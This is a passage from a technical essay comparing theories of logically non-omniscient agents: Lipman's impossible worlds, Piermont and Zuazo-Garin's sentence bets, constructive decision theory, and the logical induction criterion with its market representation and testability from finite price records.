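Tversky and Kahneman asked subjects to rank sentences and did not offer them combined bets. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin infer that most subjects would have paid extra for a combined bet, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

### Building the states

An arithmetical mistake shows how the states emerge. An envelope holds a whole number from 1 to 100, each equally likely, and the agent mistakes 91 (7 × 13) for a prime. The language has three sentences: "the number is 91", "the number is prime" and "the number is not prime". There are 25 primes up to 100, so $1 tickets on the three sentences are worth 1, 25 and 75 cents, but she values them at 1, 26 and 74. She would pay a cent to have a bet on "the number is not prime" also win if the number is 91, and nothing to have a bet on "the number is prime" do the same. She therefore misses that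 "the number is 91" implies "the number is not prime", and wrongly thinks it implies "the number is prime".

Theorem 1 of the 2026 version assumes only that the agent's preferences are reflexive and transitive. It shows that there is a set of states, and an assignment of each list to the states where it is true, with three properties. The agent perceives that a list Φ implies a list Ψ exactly when Ψ is true in every state where Φ is true. Null lists are true in no state. If two lists are both true in a state, so is some list that she perceives as implying both.

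When there are finitely many sentences, we can construct the states by grouping the lists that she perceives to imply each other and making one state for each non-null group. A list is true in a state exactly when she perceives that the state's group implies it. If she perceives that Φ implies Ψ, then any group that implies Φ also implies Ψ, so Ψ is true in every state where Φ is true. If she doesn't perceive this, then Φ is true and Ψ is not in the state made from Φ's group.

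The agent with the envelope has seven lists, which fall into five groups. Three of the resulting states are easy to describe:

- the number is 91 and prime
- the number is some other prime
- the number is not prime

The 91-and-prime state is an impossible world. The construction derives it from her willingness to pay that one extra cent, even though nobody told the theorist that she might be confused about 91. In one of the two remaining states, the list "91, not prime" is true but neither of its sentences is true. In the other, the list "prime, not prime" is true but, again, neither of its sentences is.

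These two odd states are optional. By Theorem 2 there is always a largest suitable state set and, if the lists fall into finitely many groups, a smallest one. Any set between them also fits, and the largest and smallest are unique apart from relabelling and duplicating states. In their 2023 version, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin explain why the extra states are unnecessary. The statements true in the state with only "91, not prime" and "prime, not prime" are exactly those true in both the 91-and-prime state and the not-prime state, so it adds no new possibility. Lipman's stallholder likewise had compulsory and optional worlds.

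Theorem 1 still excludes Lipman's reasoner who gets from some axioms to a lemma, and from the lemma to a theorem, but not from the axioms to the theorem. Because the lemma implies the theorem, she is indifferent between a bet on the theorem and a bet on the theorem or the lemma. Adding the axioms to the second bet makes no difference to her, because they imply the lemma. Removing the lemma then makes no difference either, because it implies the theorem. If indifference is transitive, she is therefore indifferent between a bet on the theorem and a bet on the theorem or the axioms, which means she recognizes that the axioms imply the theorem. Lipman needed an axiom about information to rule her out, but here the transitivity of indifference is enough.

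The theory does admit a close relative of Lipman's other excluded reasoner. Because "φ and ψ" is a separate sentence, the agent can perceive that something implies φ and that it implies ψ without perceiving that it implies "φ and ψ". Piermont and Zuazo-Garin state separate conditions for handling "and", "or", "not", logical equivalence and implication in general correctly, so a theorist can test them one at a time. The theorist has to supply his own account of what implies what, and what counts as a failure depends on that account. An agent who thinks 91 is prime fails the implication condition if his implications include arithmetic. If they include only the rules for "and", "or" and "not", she has a false belief about a number but makes no logical mistake.

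### From states to probabilities

Theorems 1 and 2 yield no probabilities. The 2023 version adds five axioms:

1. The ranking of bets is complete, transitive and continuous.
2. A list is worth at least as much as any list she perceives to imply it.
3. All bets that pay zero are equally good.
4. A higher payoff on the same list is better, unless the list is null.
5. Multiplying the payoffs of two bets by the same number never reverses their order.

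The theorem is that an agent satisfies these conditions if and only if she ranks bets by payoff times likelihood, where each list's likelihood is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on the states where the list is true. The list of all sentences in the language has likelihood 1. So if she is indifferent between a bet that pays $1 on some list and a bet that pays 26 cents on the whole language, the first list has likelihood 0.26. For the agent with the envelope, the likelihoods are 0.01 for the 91-and-prime state, 0.25 for the other primes and 0.74 for the rest.

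Those figures add up to 1, but the five axioms do not guarantee that. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin give an example with three states in which states 1 and 2 together have likelihood 1, states 2 and 3 together have likelihood 1, and state 2 alone has likelihood one half. For the likelihoods to be additive, states 1 and 3 would need one half each, for a total of 1.5. A stronger axiom rules out such cases. The agent's preferences must also be "articulate", which means, roughly, that whenever she denies that Φ implies Ψ, she can describe a possibility in which Φ holds and Ψ fails. If, in addition, a list is true exactly where at least one of its sentences is, there is a unique additive probability over the events that the language can describe.

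The wording of a bet fixes its payoffs even in impossible worlds, so the theorist cannot choose those payoffs to offset a change in the probabilities, as Lipman's theory allows. A bet on "the number is prime" pays in the state where the number is 91 and prime, because the sentence is true there, so its price measures that state's likelihood.

This advantage shrinks when options have more than two payoffs. Suppose the agent who hears "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist" takes "not a bank teller" to be true whenever "bank teller" in her sense is false. Option *f* pays 4 if Linda is a bank teller and 2 if she is not. Option *g* pays 3 if she is a bank teller or is a bank teller and a feminist, and 1 if she is not a bank teller. Logically, *f* pays 1 more than *g* in every case. But for this agent, if Linda is a feminist bank teller, *f* pays 2 and *g* pays both 3 and 1. Piermont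 and Zuazo-Garin assume that she prefers one option only if its lowest possible expected payoff is above the other's highest. With the earlier probabilities of 0.10 for "bank teller" and 0.30 for the conjunction, *f* is worth 2.2 and *g* between 1.2 and 1.8, so she prefers *f*. If she gave the conjunction a probability of 0.60, *g* would be worth between 1.2 and 2.4, and she would no longer prefer *f*.

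### Noticing an implication

Someone who proves a theorem learns something without learning any new fact about the world. In Savage's theory, learning always rules out states. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin describe a second kind of learning. Suppose the agent realizes that a bank teller who is a feminist is a bank teller. The agent rules out no state, but "Linda is a bank teller" becomes true in a state where it had not been, and the agent stops paying more for a bet that Linda is a feminist bank teller than for a bet that Linda is a bank teller. Their Theorem 7 covers every change of mind that preserves all the implications the agent already perceived, and represents each one by changing which sentences are true in which states. Such a change can make the agent's logic better or worse. For example, an agent who handled "and" correctly before may not do so afterwards, which never happens when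 an agent only rules out states.

Both kinds of updating keep all the old implications, which is a strong requirement. The theory describes people who notice what they had missed, but not people who take back a mistaken inference. For example, it doesn't cover the agent who learns that 91 is 7 × 13, because she has to stop believing that "the number is 91" implies "the number is prime".

An experiment by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa (2014) shows why the difference between the two kinds might matter. A hidden state is equally likely to be red or blue. A subject and two computers vote on which it is, and the subject wins $20 if the majority is right. The subject sees a signal that is correct two times in three. The computers know the state. If it is red, both vote red, and if it is blue, each votes blue with probability 2/3. The subject's vote matters only if the computers disagree, which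 happens only if the state is blue, so she should always vote blue. After 40 rounds, 80% of subjects still did not vote this way. Subjects did much better when they saw the computers' votes first.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin model a subject who treats "my vote decides the outcome" as unrelated to the colour. After a red signal, she thinks red is twice as likely as blue and votes red. Seeing split votes rules out every red state, which is enough to correct her vote. They suspect that she also realises only then that her vote is decisive. To test this, they propose checking whether she would pay to add "my vote decides the outcome" to a bet on blue before seeing the votes but not afterwards. The experiment did not elicit such bets, so their account of the subjects' beliefs is an assumption chosen to fit the votes.

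### Options as small programs

In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) treat options as programs. They start with a finite set of basic choices, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", and a finite set of yes/no tests, such as "the economy will be strong next year". Tests can be combined with "and" and "not". If *t* is a test and *a* and *b* are choices, then "if *t* then *a* else *b*" is also a choice, so programs can be nested. Lipman's box becomes "if the 10,000th digit is 1 then $0 else $200", which is a different program from "$200".

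The main axiom is a version of the cancellation axiom from measurement theory. Once every basic test has an answer, each program selects one basic choice. Suppose two lists of programs have the same length and, whatever the answers, select the same basic choices, counting repetitions. Suppose also that the agent finds each program on the first list, except the last, at least as good as its counterpart on the second. The axiom then requires her to find the last program on the second list at least as good as its counterpart on the first. Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the axiom, because the two lists have the same total expected utility. If the first list's programs are at least as good in every place but the last, its last program can be no better than its counterpart.

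Several principles follow from this one condition. Applied to the lists (*a*, *b*, *c*) and (*b*, *c*, *a*), it makes preferences transitive. Applied to the lists ("if *t* then *a* else *c*", "if *t* then *b* else *d*") and ("if *t* then *b* else *c*", "if *t* then *a* else *d*"), it gives the sure-thing principle. Both lists come down to *a* and *b* if *t* is true, and to *c* and *d* if it is false. So if *a* is at least as good as *b* when the "else" branch is *c*, it still is when that branch is *d*. Applied to lists with a single program, the condition makes her indifferent between any two programs that always come down to the same choice.

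Blume and colleagues prove from such axioms that the agent ranks programs by expected utility, for some states, outcomes, probability over the states, utility function over the outcomes, and reading of each program as a function from states to outcomes. If her preferences are incomplete, a set of probabilities and utilities replaces the single pair. Because the outcomes are part of the construction, a theorist may count "$200 when the digit is 1" and "$200 when it is not" as different outcomes. The theorist can then double the probability of a state and halve the utilities there without changing any ranking. As with Lipman's impossible worlds, the agent's preferences therefore don't determine her beliefs separately from her values.

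Blume and colleagues also give each agent a theory, AX, which is a set of tests that she takes for granted. An interpretation respects AX if it makes every test in AX true in every state. AX can include tests that are not logical truths, such as "the sun will rise tomorrow".

They illustrate its use with a study of framing by Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982), in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some people read how many of 100 patients survived, for example that 90 lived through surgery, and others read how many died. In the survival version 18% chose radiation, and in the mortality version 44% did. Blume and colleagues treat "90 live" and "10 die" as separate tests. If AX does not connect them, an agent may rank surgery differently under the two descriptions without violating any axiom. If AX contains the statement that *k* people live exactly when 100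 − *k* die, the agent must treat the descriptions alike.

AX does the same for Lipman's digit. An agent whose AX leaves out "the digit is not 1" can value the box at $180, while one whose AX includes it must treat the box as $200 in cash. The first agent needs no impossible worlds in the technical sense, because "the digit is 1" is a basic test and the rules for "and" and "not" do not settle it. But she must still know everything that follows from AX by those rules. This requirement is close to Garber's proposal of omniscience about a limited part of logic, and Eells's complaint that such a requirement is too strict applies here too. Twenty basic tests have more than a million combinations of answers, and the agent must treat two programs alike if they agree on every combination.

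Blume and colleagues therefore also consider nonstandard interpretations, in which a state may make both *t* and "not *t*" true, or neither. "If *t* then *a* else *b*" and "if not *t* then *b* else *a*" can then give different results. In a state where neither test is true, the first program gives *b* and the second gives *a*. Each program still has one result in every state, because the rule for running it depends only on whether its test is true. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's options list several sentences with different payoffs and have no such rule, so the same kind of confusion gives them a range of values.

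### What each theory observes and leaves out

| Theory | What the theorist observes | What the theorem supplies | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipman | Rankings of acts on consistent states, one for every information set | Impossible worlds, payoffs in them, probabilities and utilities | Agents for whom being informative is not transitive, or who see a connection only when told two things together |
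| Piermont and Zuazo-Garin | One ranking of sentence bets | States and the sentences true in them, and likelihoods under further axioms | Agents whose indifferences are not transitive |
| Blume and colleagues | One ranking of programs, possibly incomplete | States, outcomes, probabilities and utilities | Agents who violate cancellation, which under standard interpretations includes anyone confused about "and" and "not" |

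In their 2023 version, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin share Lipman's worry about observing so many rankings, and add that an agent learns which states are real from being offered acts defined on consistent states. Their theory needs only the preferences she forms before she learns anything. But a bet described in words also gives her information. Someone offered "the number is 91" as an addition to a bet on "not prime" may try dividing 91 by 7. Someone who sees "bank teller" listed with "bank teller and a feminist" may stop reading the first as excluding feminists. The definition of perceived implication compares her valuations across many lists, so it gives the right answer only if reading one list does not change how she understands the next.

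## What each standard characterises and what a finite record can test

De Finetti proved that prices avoid a Dutch book if and only if they form a probability. Lipman's theorem is also an equivalence, given one of his two extra conditions. Garrabrant and colleagues argue in one direction only. In their setting, a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and a trader is a rule that decides each day, from the prices so far, which shares to buy and sell. A trader exploits the prices if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. They define a logical inductor as a sequence of daily prices on sentences that no polynomial-time trader exploits, and call this requirement the logical induction criterion. They prove that an algorithm can produce such prices, and derive good properties from the definition, for example that the price of every provable sentence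 approaches $1. Those properties need not imply inexploitability. For example, a reasoner could price every sentence at $0 until somebody proves it and at $1 afterwards. It ends up right about every theorem, but a trader that recognises a family of theorems before they are proved can buy them for nothing and collect $1 on each.

John Wentworth's forum post *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* (2019) sketches a proof of the converse, that the prices of any logical inductor are the prices of some market of traders. Wentworth compares this with decision theory, where it is useful to know that maximising expected utility has attractive properties, but we would really like to know that any decision rule with those properties amounts to maximising expected utility.

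### A market behind every logical inductor

Wentworth starts with any set of prices and one trader, T. He then adds a second participant, M, which stands for the rest of the market and always takes the opposite side of T's trades. If T buys five shares in "the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1" at 10 cents each, M sells them. Every purchase has a matching sale, so the market clears at these prices.

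This works for any prices, including foolish ones, so it proves nothing until the traders have budgets. Suppose that "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day and T buys one share a day. Once a proof is out, M loses 50 cents on each share it sells. With $100, M can keep selling for 200 days. After that, T has no one to buy from and the market no longer clears at 50 cents. But if T cannot exploit the prices, there is a limit to what T can win. M loses what T wins, so the same limit applies to M's losses, and a large enough finite budget lets M trade for ever.

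Wentworth then puts every polynomial-time trader into the market at once and lets M offset their combined trades. He takes the budgeting details from Garrabrant and colleagues, who list all the polynomial-time traders and include a copy of each for every whole-dollar budget. The copy of trader *k* with a budget of *b* dollars trades at 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ of its full size. All the copies of all the traders together can never lose more than $2.

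Wentworth's condition for extending the argument to infinitely many traders, that their total budget is finite, doesn't justify the extension. A finite total budget limits what the traders can lose, but bounding M's losses requires a limit on what they can win. Each copy's winnings have a limit, but the limits may grow along the list. If the *j*th copy could win 4ʲ dollars at full size and traded at 1/2ʲ of that size, the copies could still win 2 + 4 + 8 + … dollars in total. One can repair the argument by shrinking each copy according to how much it could win at the prices in question, so that the *j*th copy can neither win nor lose more than 1/2ʲ dollars. M then never loses more than $1. But the sizes now depend on winnings over all future days, and the argument doesn't show that a computer could calculate them.

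The converse is also true. Suppose that some prices clear a market of this kind, where the polynomial-time traders can lose only a finite sum between them and M has a finite budget. If a trader exploited the prices, one of its budgeted copies would too. The other copies could not lose enough to offset its winnings, so M would have to lose without limit, which its budget does not allow. The exploitability approach therefore does have an "if and only if" theorem. Prices form a logical inductor exactly when they clear some market that contains every polynomial-time trader and a counterparty with a finite budget.

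As a comment under the post points out, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues has a single "supertrader", which combines all the budgeted copies, and seemingly no separate M trading against it. The algorithm chooses the prices on day *n* so that the supertrader's orders that day can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. The supertrader's total gain therefore never reaches $1, and we can think of the price-setting algorithm as an M with a budget of $1.

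### What the market leaves open

Wentworth says that the representation leaves the budgets and M free, and calls the freedom in M huge. Lipman's theorem has a similar freedom. In both cases the theorist works out one element last and chooses it to give the required totals. This element is the payoffs in impossible worlds for Lipman and M's trades for Wentworth. To stop it from fitting everything, Lipman requires the consistent states to have positive probability, and Wentworth requires M's budget to be finite.

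The representation of Lipman's agent, however, shows more about her. Lipman proves exactly how far her preferences determine the worlds. Each information set has a collection of all the sentences that she thinks would add nothing to it. (He sets aside sentences that contradict themselves.) Every world that contains the information set must contain the whole collection, and each collection must be exactly what some group of worlds has in common. When the stallholder has been told nothing, her collection is empty. All her candidate worlds except the blank one contain "it will rain or it won't", so the representation must include the blank world, which shows that the remark is news to her.

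A logical inductor's market has no such feature. It contains the same polynomial-time traders whichever logical inductor it represents, so only the budgets and M can distinguish one inductor from another. Neither describes the inductor on its own, since a theorist who changes the budgets can change M to keep the same prices. Wentworth adds that a logical inductor need not work by simulating a market. Some market yields the same prices, just as, for Lipman, some set of worlds yields the agent's choices.

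### A hundred days of bad prices

The theorem requires M to have some finite budget but does not limit its size. This greatly limits what we can learn from watching a reasoner's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is, a property they call closure under finite perturbations. In their example, a logical inductor remains one even if every price is set to 0 on the 23rd day.

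Suppose a reasoner prices every sentence of the form "the *n*th decimal digit of π is a 7" at 90 cents for 100 days, and from day 101 posts the prices of a logical inductor. A trader that sells one share in the *n*th sentence on each day *n* collects $90 over the 100 days. Eight of the first 100 decimal digits are 7s, so it pays out $8 and keeps $82. A trader that sells 1,000 shares a day keeps $82,000. For any sum, some trader wins that much in the first 100 days, but no trader wins an unlimited amount, because each one sells a finite number of shares before the opportunity ends.

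A trader cannot exploit the later prices by remembering the early ones either. Suppose some trader did exploit the whole sequence. We could then build another that does nothing for 100 days and afterwards places the same orders as the first, using 90 cents wherever the first trader's rule refers to an early price of a digit sentence. The new trader takes hardly any longer to run, and its total differs from the first trader's only by the finite result of 100 days' trading. It would therefore exploit the unaltered logical inductor, which no polynomial-time trader can do.

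No finite record of prices can therefore refute the claim that they come from a logical inductor, because we can continue any record with a logical inductor's prices and the whole sequence will meet the criterion. A finite record cannot confirm the claim either, since the reasoner might price "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents from tomorrow onwards. Any actual reasoner stops after finitely many days, so the criterion alone rules out nothing it might do in its lifetime. Weaker traders would not change this. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that allowing only traders that take on the order of *n*² steps on day *n* would give "dumber" inductors that run faster, but 100 days of bad prices would still lose the reasoner only a finite sum.

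The criterion can still rule out procedures. Anyone who knows that a program will always price "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents can prove that it is not a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their program is one. Both proofs use the program itself, from which we can work out its prices on future days.

### Limits fixed in advance

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the properties they prove hold only in the limit or asymptotically, "with poor convergence bounds". But their construction also implies a limit on each trader's winnings every day. The supertrader's total gain stays below $1, and its budgeted copies of the traders cannot lose more than $2 together. So no copy can be more than $3 ahead at its reduced size, because the others could not lose enough to keep the total below $1.

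The first trader on the list, with a budget of $1, trades at a quarter of its full size. All the other copies together can lose at most $1.75, so the first trader can gain at most $2.75 at reduced size, or $11 at full size. The limit for the tenth trader with the same budget is $6,143, and it roughly doubles with each further place on the list.

A finite record can refute the claim that certain prices come from this algorithm with a given list of traders. If the first trader has never risked as much as $1 and is now $12 ahead, the claim is false. But the criterion does not specify a list, so someone who wants to defend the same prices as a logical inductor's can always move the successful trader further down, where $12 is well within its limit. This freedom to choose the budgets is one reason the criterion is hard to test, and a theorist who wanted a testable version could begin by fixing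 the budgets.

Such a version would judge a reasoner by the order of the list as well as by the reasoner's prices. A trader that looks for a simple pattern in the digits of π might come third or three-thousandth, depending on the programming language the theorist uses to write the traders. If it came three-thousandth, its limit would have more than 900 digits. The limits would be informative only for traders near the top, and the theorist would need a reason for putting those traders there.

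### What choices can refute

Lipman's consistency condition looks much easier to refute, since four rankings are enough. In the earlier choice between $100 and the box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1, suppose mathematicians have proved that a certain large number is prime if the digit is 1, and have also proved that this number is divisible by 7. Together, these facts show that the box holds $200. An agent might prefer the $100 and rank all acts the same way whether she has heard neither fact, only the one about primes, or only the one about divisibility, but switch to the box after hearing both. Consistency excludes agents like her, who see a connection only when they hear two facts together.

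Each of the four rankings covers infinitely many acts, so no finite number of choices can show that two rankings are the same, although one choice can show that they differ. However many choices the agent makes, the fact about primes might have changed her mind about some pair of acts that nobody offered her. Lipman notes that an agent who recognises no equivalences, except between an information set and itself, has consistent preferences. A defender of his theory could therefore suppose that every piece of information has some effect on the agent being tested, and that the experimenter has not yet found the acts that reveal it.

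A few choices can also refute the theory's requirement that a numerical function represent the agent's preferences. If an agent strictly prefers *f* to *g*, *g* to *h*, and *h* to *f* while her information stays the same, no such function exists. Lipman adopts this requirement to study failures of logical omniscience apart from other limitations, though he doesn't regard it as innocuous in a theory of bounded rationality. A cycle therefore counts against the theory without revealing anything about how the agent handles logic.

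To test consistency itself with a few choices, the theorist has to assume something about the form of the rankings. Suppose that, whatever the stallholder has heard, she weighs earnings in wet weather against earnings in dry weather in a proportion that is the same for every act. One indifference then determines her whole ranking given what she has heard. For example, her indifference between $2 if it is wet and $1 if it is dry determines her ranking before anyone mentions the weather. One exact indifference for each piece of information would be enough to reveal an inconsistent agent. But Lipman's theorem allows rankings of any form that a number can represent, so an inconsistent result might only show that the assumption about proportions was wrong.

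Lipman describes his doubt about a conclusive test as a drawback of assuming less about how the agent responds to information. One obstacle is that people cannot unlearn things. An experimenter can observe what the agent chooses after hearing about the primes, and then after also hearing about the divisibility, but can no longer find out what she would have chosen after hearing only about the divisibility. The experimenter would have to ask someone else and assume that the two people reason alike. A computer program that can restart from the same state would avoid this problem.

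### One time and the long run

The four rankings in this test all belong to the agent at one time and differ only in what she might hear. Lipman's theorem is about the pattern that such rankings form, and it does not require her reasoning to improve over time. The logical induction criterion applies instead to an infinite sequence of prices and does not constrain the prices on any single day.

An agent can therefore meet either standard and do badly on the other kind of test. The stallholder satisfies Lipman's conditions, and one of her representations gives "it will rain or it won't" a probability of two-thirds. If she sold shares in that sentence at two-thirds of a dollar every day, a trader could buy one a day and gain a third of a dollar each time without risk, so she would not be a logical inductor. The logical inductor with the ruined 23rd day offers a sentence and its negation for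 nothing on that day. Anyone who takes one share of each is certain to collect $1, but the offer lasts only a day, so the agent still meets the logical induction criterion.

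## Whether a logical inductor's prices can be recovered from choices

Savage's theory derives an agent's probabilities from its choices, whereas a logical inductor is defined as a sequence of prices on sentences. Suppose an agent uses these prices to choose bets, and we see only its choices. Could we recover the prices? Nobody seems to have published an attempt to do this for a logical inductor, so we have to reason from the definitions.

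### A ranking for each day

Let *P*ₙ(*A*) be the price of the sentence *A* on day *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues read a price of 50% as an offer to buy or sell shares in the sentence for 50 cents each that day. The obvious way to turn these prices into preferences is to rank a $1 ticket on *A* above a $1 ticket on *B* on day *n* when *P*ₙ(*A*) is higher than *P*ₙ(*B*), and to rank them equally when the prices are equal. Savage used the same idea in reverse, taking an agent to think one event at least as probable as another if she is at least as happy to have the better of two prizes depend on the first event as on the second. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, calls such bets "test acts". They share the same two prizes and differ only in the event that decides between them.

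The ranking is complete and transitive from the first day, however inaccurate the prices, because it compares numbers. It may take longer to respect logical relations between claims. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a program *prg* and the claims that *prg*(7) = 0 and that *prg*(7) = 1, at most one of which can be true. They point out that a reasoner could be coherent in the limit and still give both claims a probability of 100% until it had finished running the program. Besides being coherent in the limit, a logical inductor must learn patterns of mutual exclusion sooner than that, but the criterion sets no deadline for a particular pair of prices to respect them.

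A ranking of sentences by a logical inductor's prices on a given day can treat logically equivalent sentences differently. The prices of *A* and "*A* and *A*" converge to the same limit, but they might be 40 cents and 38 cents on day 50, and the second might be higher on day 51. Because a ranking ignores the size of a gap, the two sentences could swap places every day forever while the gap shrank towards zero. Only a ranking by the limiting prices has to treat them as equal.

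Some equivalent sentences have very different prices. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct gives a nonzero price to only finitely many sentences on any one day. "1 + 1 = 2" can therefore cost 99 cents on a day when the same statement, followed by a million repetitions of "and 1 + 1 = 2", costs nothing.

### The axioms for sentence bets

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's theory of sentence bets should suit a logical inductor's ranking of bets, since both depend on wording. The first theorem in their 2026 version assumes only that preferences are reflexive and transitive, so it supplies a set of states for the inductor on any day. To get likelihoods as well, we need the five axioms of the 2023 version, which concern bets of *x* dollars on a list of sentences. A natural value for such a bet is *x* times the price of the sentence formed by joining the list with "or".

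Three of the axioms then hold immediately. The values are numbers, so the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. Bets that pay zero are all worth zero, and multiplying the payoffs of two bets by the same number doesn't change their order.

Every day, this algorithm violates the axiom that a list is worth at least as much as any list the agent perceives to imply it. Take a sentence ψ longer than any sentence with a nonzero price today. Every "or" sentence that contains ψ is longer still, so its price is also zero. Adding "1 + 1 = 2" to a list that contains ψ therefore leaves the value of the bet at zero. By Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's definition, the inductor perceives that "1 + 1 = 2" implies ψ, so the axiom requires a ticket on ψ to be worth at least 99 cents, although its price is zero.

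We can repair this by valuing a list at the highest price of any "or" sentence made from some or all of its members. This is reasonable because the holder of a bet can always ignore some of the ways it might win. A list is then never worth less than a shorter list it contains. If adding φ to ψ makes no difference, then ψ is worth as much as the two together, and therefore at least as much as φ, so the axiom holds. The last axiom, that a higher payoff on a list is better unless the list is null, can still fail if a list is worth exactly zero but adds value to a longer list. It holds in any finite language where every sentence has a positive price.

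In such a language the theorem recovers the prices only up to a common factor. It assigns likelihood 1 to the list of all sentences, which the inductor may value at 97 cents on day *n*. In that case, each recovered likelihood is the price divided by 0.97. The likelihoods also need not be additive on any given day, since *A* and "not *A*" might cost 52 and 50 cents.

Perceived implications are harder to recover from an inductor's choices than likelihoods are. The definition of perceived implication requires exact indifference, and an inductor's prices are seldom exactly equal. If a ticket on "the streets are wet" costs 40 cents and one on "the streets are wet or it is raining" costs 40.01, then by the definition the inductor does not perceive that rain implies wet streets, although it has almost learned this. Treating differences of up to, say, half a cent as indifference would violate the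 theorem's requirement that indifference be transitive, because 40 cents would tie with 40.4, and 40.4 with 40.8, but 40 would not tie with 40.8.

A theorist who saw only the prices of single sentences, as in the July 2020 version of Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's paper, would learn less. Any such prices fit some set of states with ordinary additive probabilities, if we may choose which sentences are true in which states. For example, we can draw a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and count a sentence as true if its price is above that number. Each sentence is then true with probability equal to its price, though the sentences that are true together may make no logical sense.

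As with Linda, the theorist can often attribute an inductor's errors to its probabilities and treat its logic as perfect. This fails when logically equivalent sentences have different prices, because perfect logic makes them true in the same states, and one set of states cannot have two likelihoods. If an inductor prices *A* at 40 cents and "*A* and *A*" at 38, the theorist has to attribute the error to its logic.

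### Two digits and Lipman's consistency

Lipman needs a ranking for every piece of information the agent might hear, and prices can also provide these rankings. The price of *A* conditional on *I* is the price of "*A* and *I*" divided by the price of *I*. Because his acts don't distinguish between equivalent sentences, the theorist would have to pick one sentence to describe each state and ignore the rest.

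Suppose we have done this and the inductor's language also has a sentence for rain. The stallholder uses the inductor's prices to choose between selling umbrellas, which earn $30 if it rains, and ice cream, which earns $20 if it is dry. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time has sent her tomorrow's forecast in code. It is "dry" if the 10,000th and 20,000th digits of π are both even or both odd, and "rain" otherwise. Both digits are even, but she doesn't know that. With no better information, the inductor should give each digit a 50% chance of being even, so rain also has a 50% chance, and she expects $15 from umbrellas and $10 from ice cream.

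If she hears only that the first digit is even, her probability of rain and her choice stay the same, because the second digit could still be odd or even. The same is true if she hears only about the second digit. If she hears about both, she can read the forecast, and her probability of rain falls to 20%. Umbrellas then have an expected value of $6 and ice cream $16, so she switches to ice cream.

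Both facts about π are true in every consistent state. So by Lipman's definition, either fact alone is as informative to her as being told nothing, but the two together are more informative. This violates his consistency condition, so no extended state set preserves the equivalences she recognises. Yet she has made no mistake, because anyone who could not compute the digits ought to use the code this way.

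A real inductor would probably pass this test. It would price a remote digit being even at something like 49.98 cents, so each fact alone would shift the odds of rain very slightly, and the inductor would not count as treating either fact as uninformative. If it recognised no equivalences at all, it would meet Lipman's condition, but only because of small errors in its prices. It would violate the condition if those errors disappeared before it learned the digits.

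### Obstacles to an experiment

The argument so far has derived choices from prices. An experimenter would have to infer prices from choices, which could be difficult for several reasons.

A logical inductor works alongside a deductive process, a procedure that publishes more proven sentences each day. If the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, they prove neither the continuum hypothesis nor its negation, so a deductive process based on them will never publish either, and a ticket on either will never pay. Garrabrant and colleagues can still assess a trader who holds shares in such a sentence, because they value the shares in every world that the published theorems leave open. But a chooser who wants dollars would find the ticket worthless whatever its price.

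The experimenter could refund the cost of any ticket still undecided on a fixed date, but the ticket's price would then measure the probability that the sentence is true given that it is decided by that date. Consider the sentence "this program eventually halts", which is easy to confirm if the program halts and may be impossible to refute if it does not. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the program halts before the date, a 5% chance that someone proves by then that it never will, and a 90% chance that the question is still open. The refundable ticket is worth 50 cents, even if the chance that the program ever halts is only 6%.

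A better reply is to let the ticket pay the inductor's own price for the sentence on some later day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's price for a sentence comes to agree, in the long run, with its expectation of its own later price, so this ticket should be worth about *P*ₙ(*A*). The experimenter then measures a forecast of a price, and a price on an undecidable sentence may be nothing more than that. The method also needs a chooser that cannot influence its own later prices, since otherwise it would gain by raising them.

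Prices also change during the experiment. An agent might choose *A* over *B* on Monday, *B* over *C* on Tuesday and *C* over *A* on Wednesday, even though its preferences are transitive on each day. To avoid this, the experimenter could have a person rank all the tickets at once and then honour one comparison picked at random. With a program, we can rerun the calculation for day *n* before every question.

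An offer may itself be evidence. If a stranger offers to sell a ticket on a digit for 2 cents, a sensible buyer wonders whether the stranger has computed the digit. The experimenter can remove this suspicion by fixing the list of sentences beforehand and letting a visible random device set the terms. The bare algorithm doesn't have this problem, because it calculates each day's prices from the published theorems and its own earlier prices, without using anyone's actual offers.

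An agent's valuation of money can distort the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues let traders buy any number of shares at the posted price, which suits a reasoner for whom every dollar counts the same at any stake. Suppose instead that an agent with no other money values an amount by its square root. If she thinks *A* has an even chance, she will pay only 25 cents for a $1 ticket, because the square root of 0.25 is one half. Neth describes how Ramsey dealt with this. We find a medium outcome that she values exactly as much as a bet between a best and a worst outcome, and the event's probability is

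(*u*(medium) − *u*(worst)) / (*u*(best) − *u*(worst)).

If *u* is the square root, 25 cents gives (0.5 − 0)/(1 − 0), or one half, as it should. But we need to know *u*, and Ramsey's method of finding it assumes that she maximises expected utility.

Test acts avoid this, since anyone who prefers $1 to nothing would rather have the dollar depend on the sentence they consider more likely. Test acts only rank sentences, but the digits of π can supply a numerical scale. If no efficient method predicts the digits, a logical inductor learns to price a ticket that pays $1 if "the *n*th digit of π is 0, 1 or 2" at about 30 cents for large *n*. If the agent ranks a $1 ticket on *A* between that ticket and one on "the *n*th digit is 0, 1, 2 or 3", the price of *A* lies between about 30 and 40 cents. Using pairs of digits, we could measure the price to within about a cent.

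Finally, an inductor posts prices but has no aims and makes no choices, so someone has to add a rule that chooses between tickets. The ranking we recover then depends partly on that rule. If the rule always chose the cheaper ticket, an observer who assumed it chose the more likely one would get the ranking backwards. We can exclude this by reading the program, but then we can also read the prices directly and don't need to infer them from choices.

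### A randomised offer

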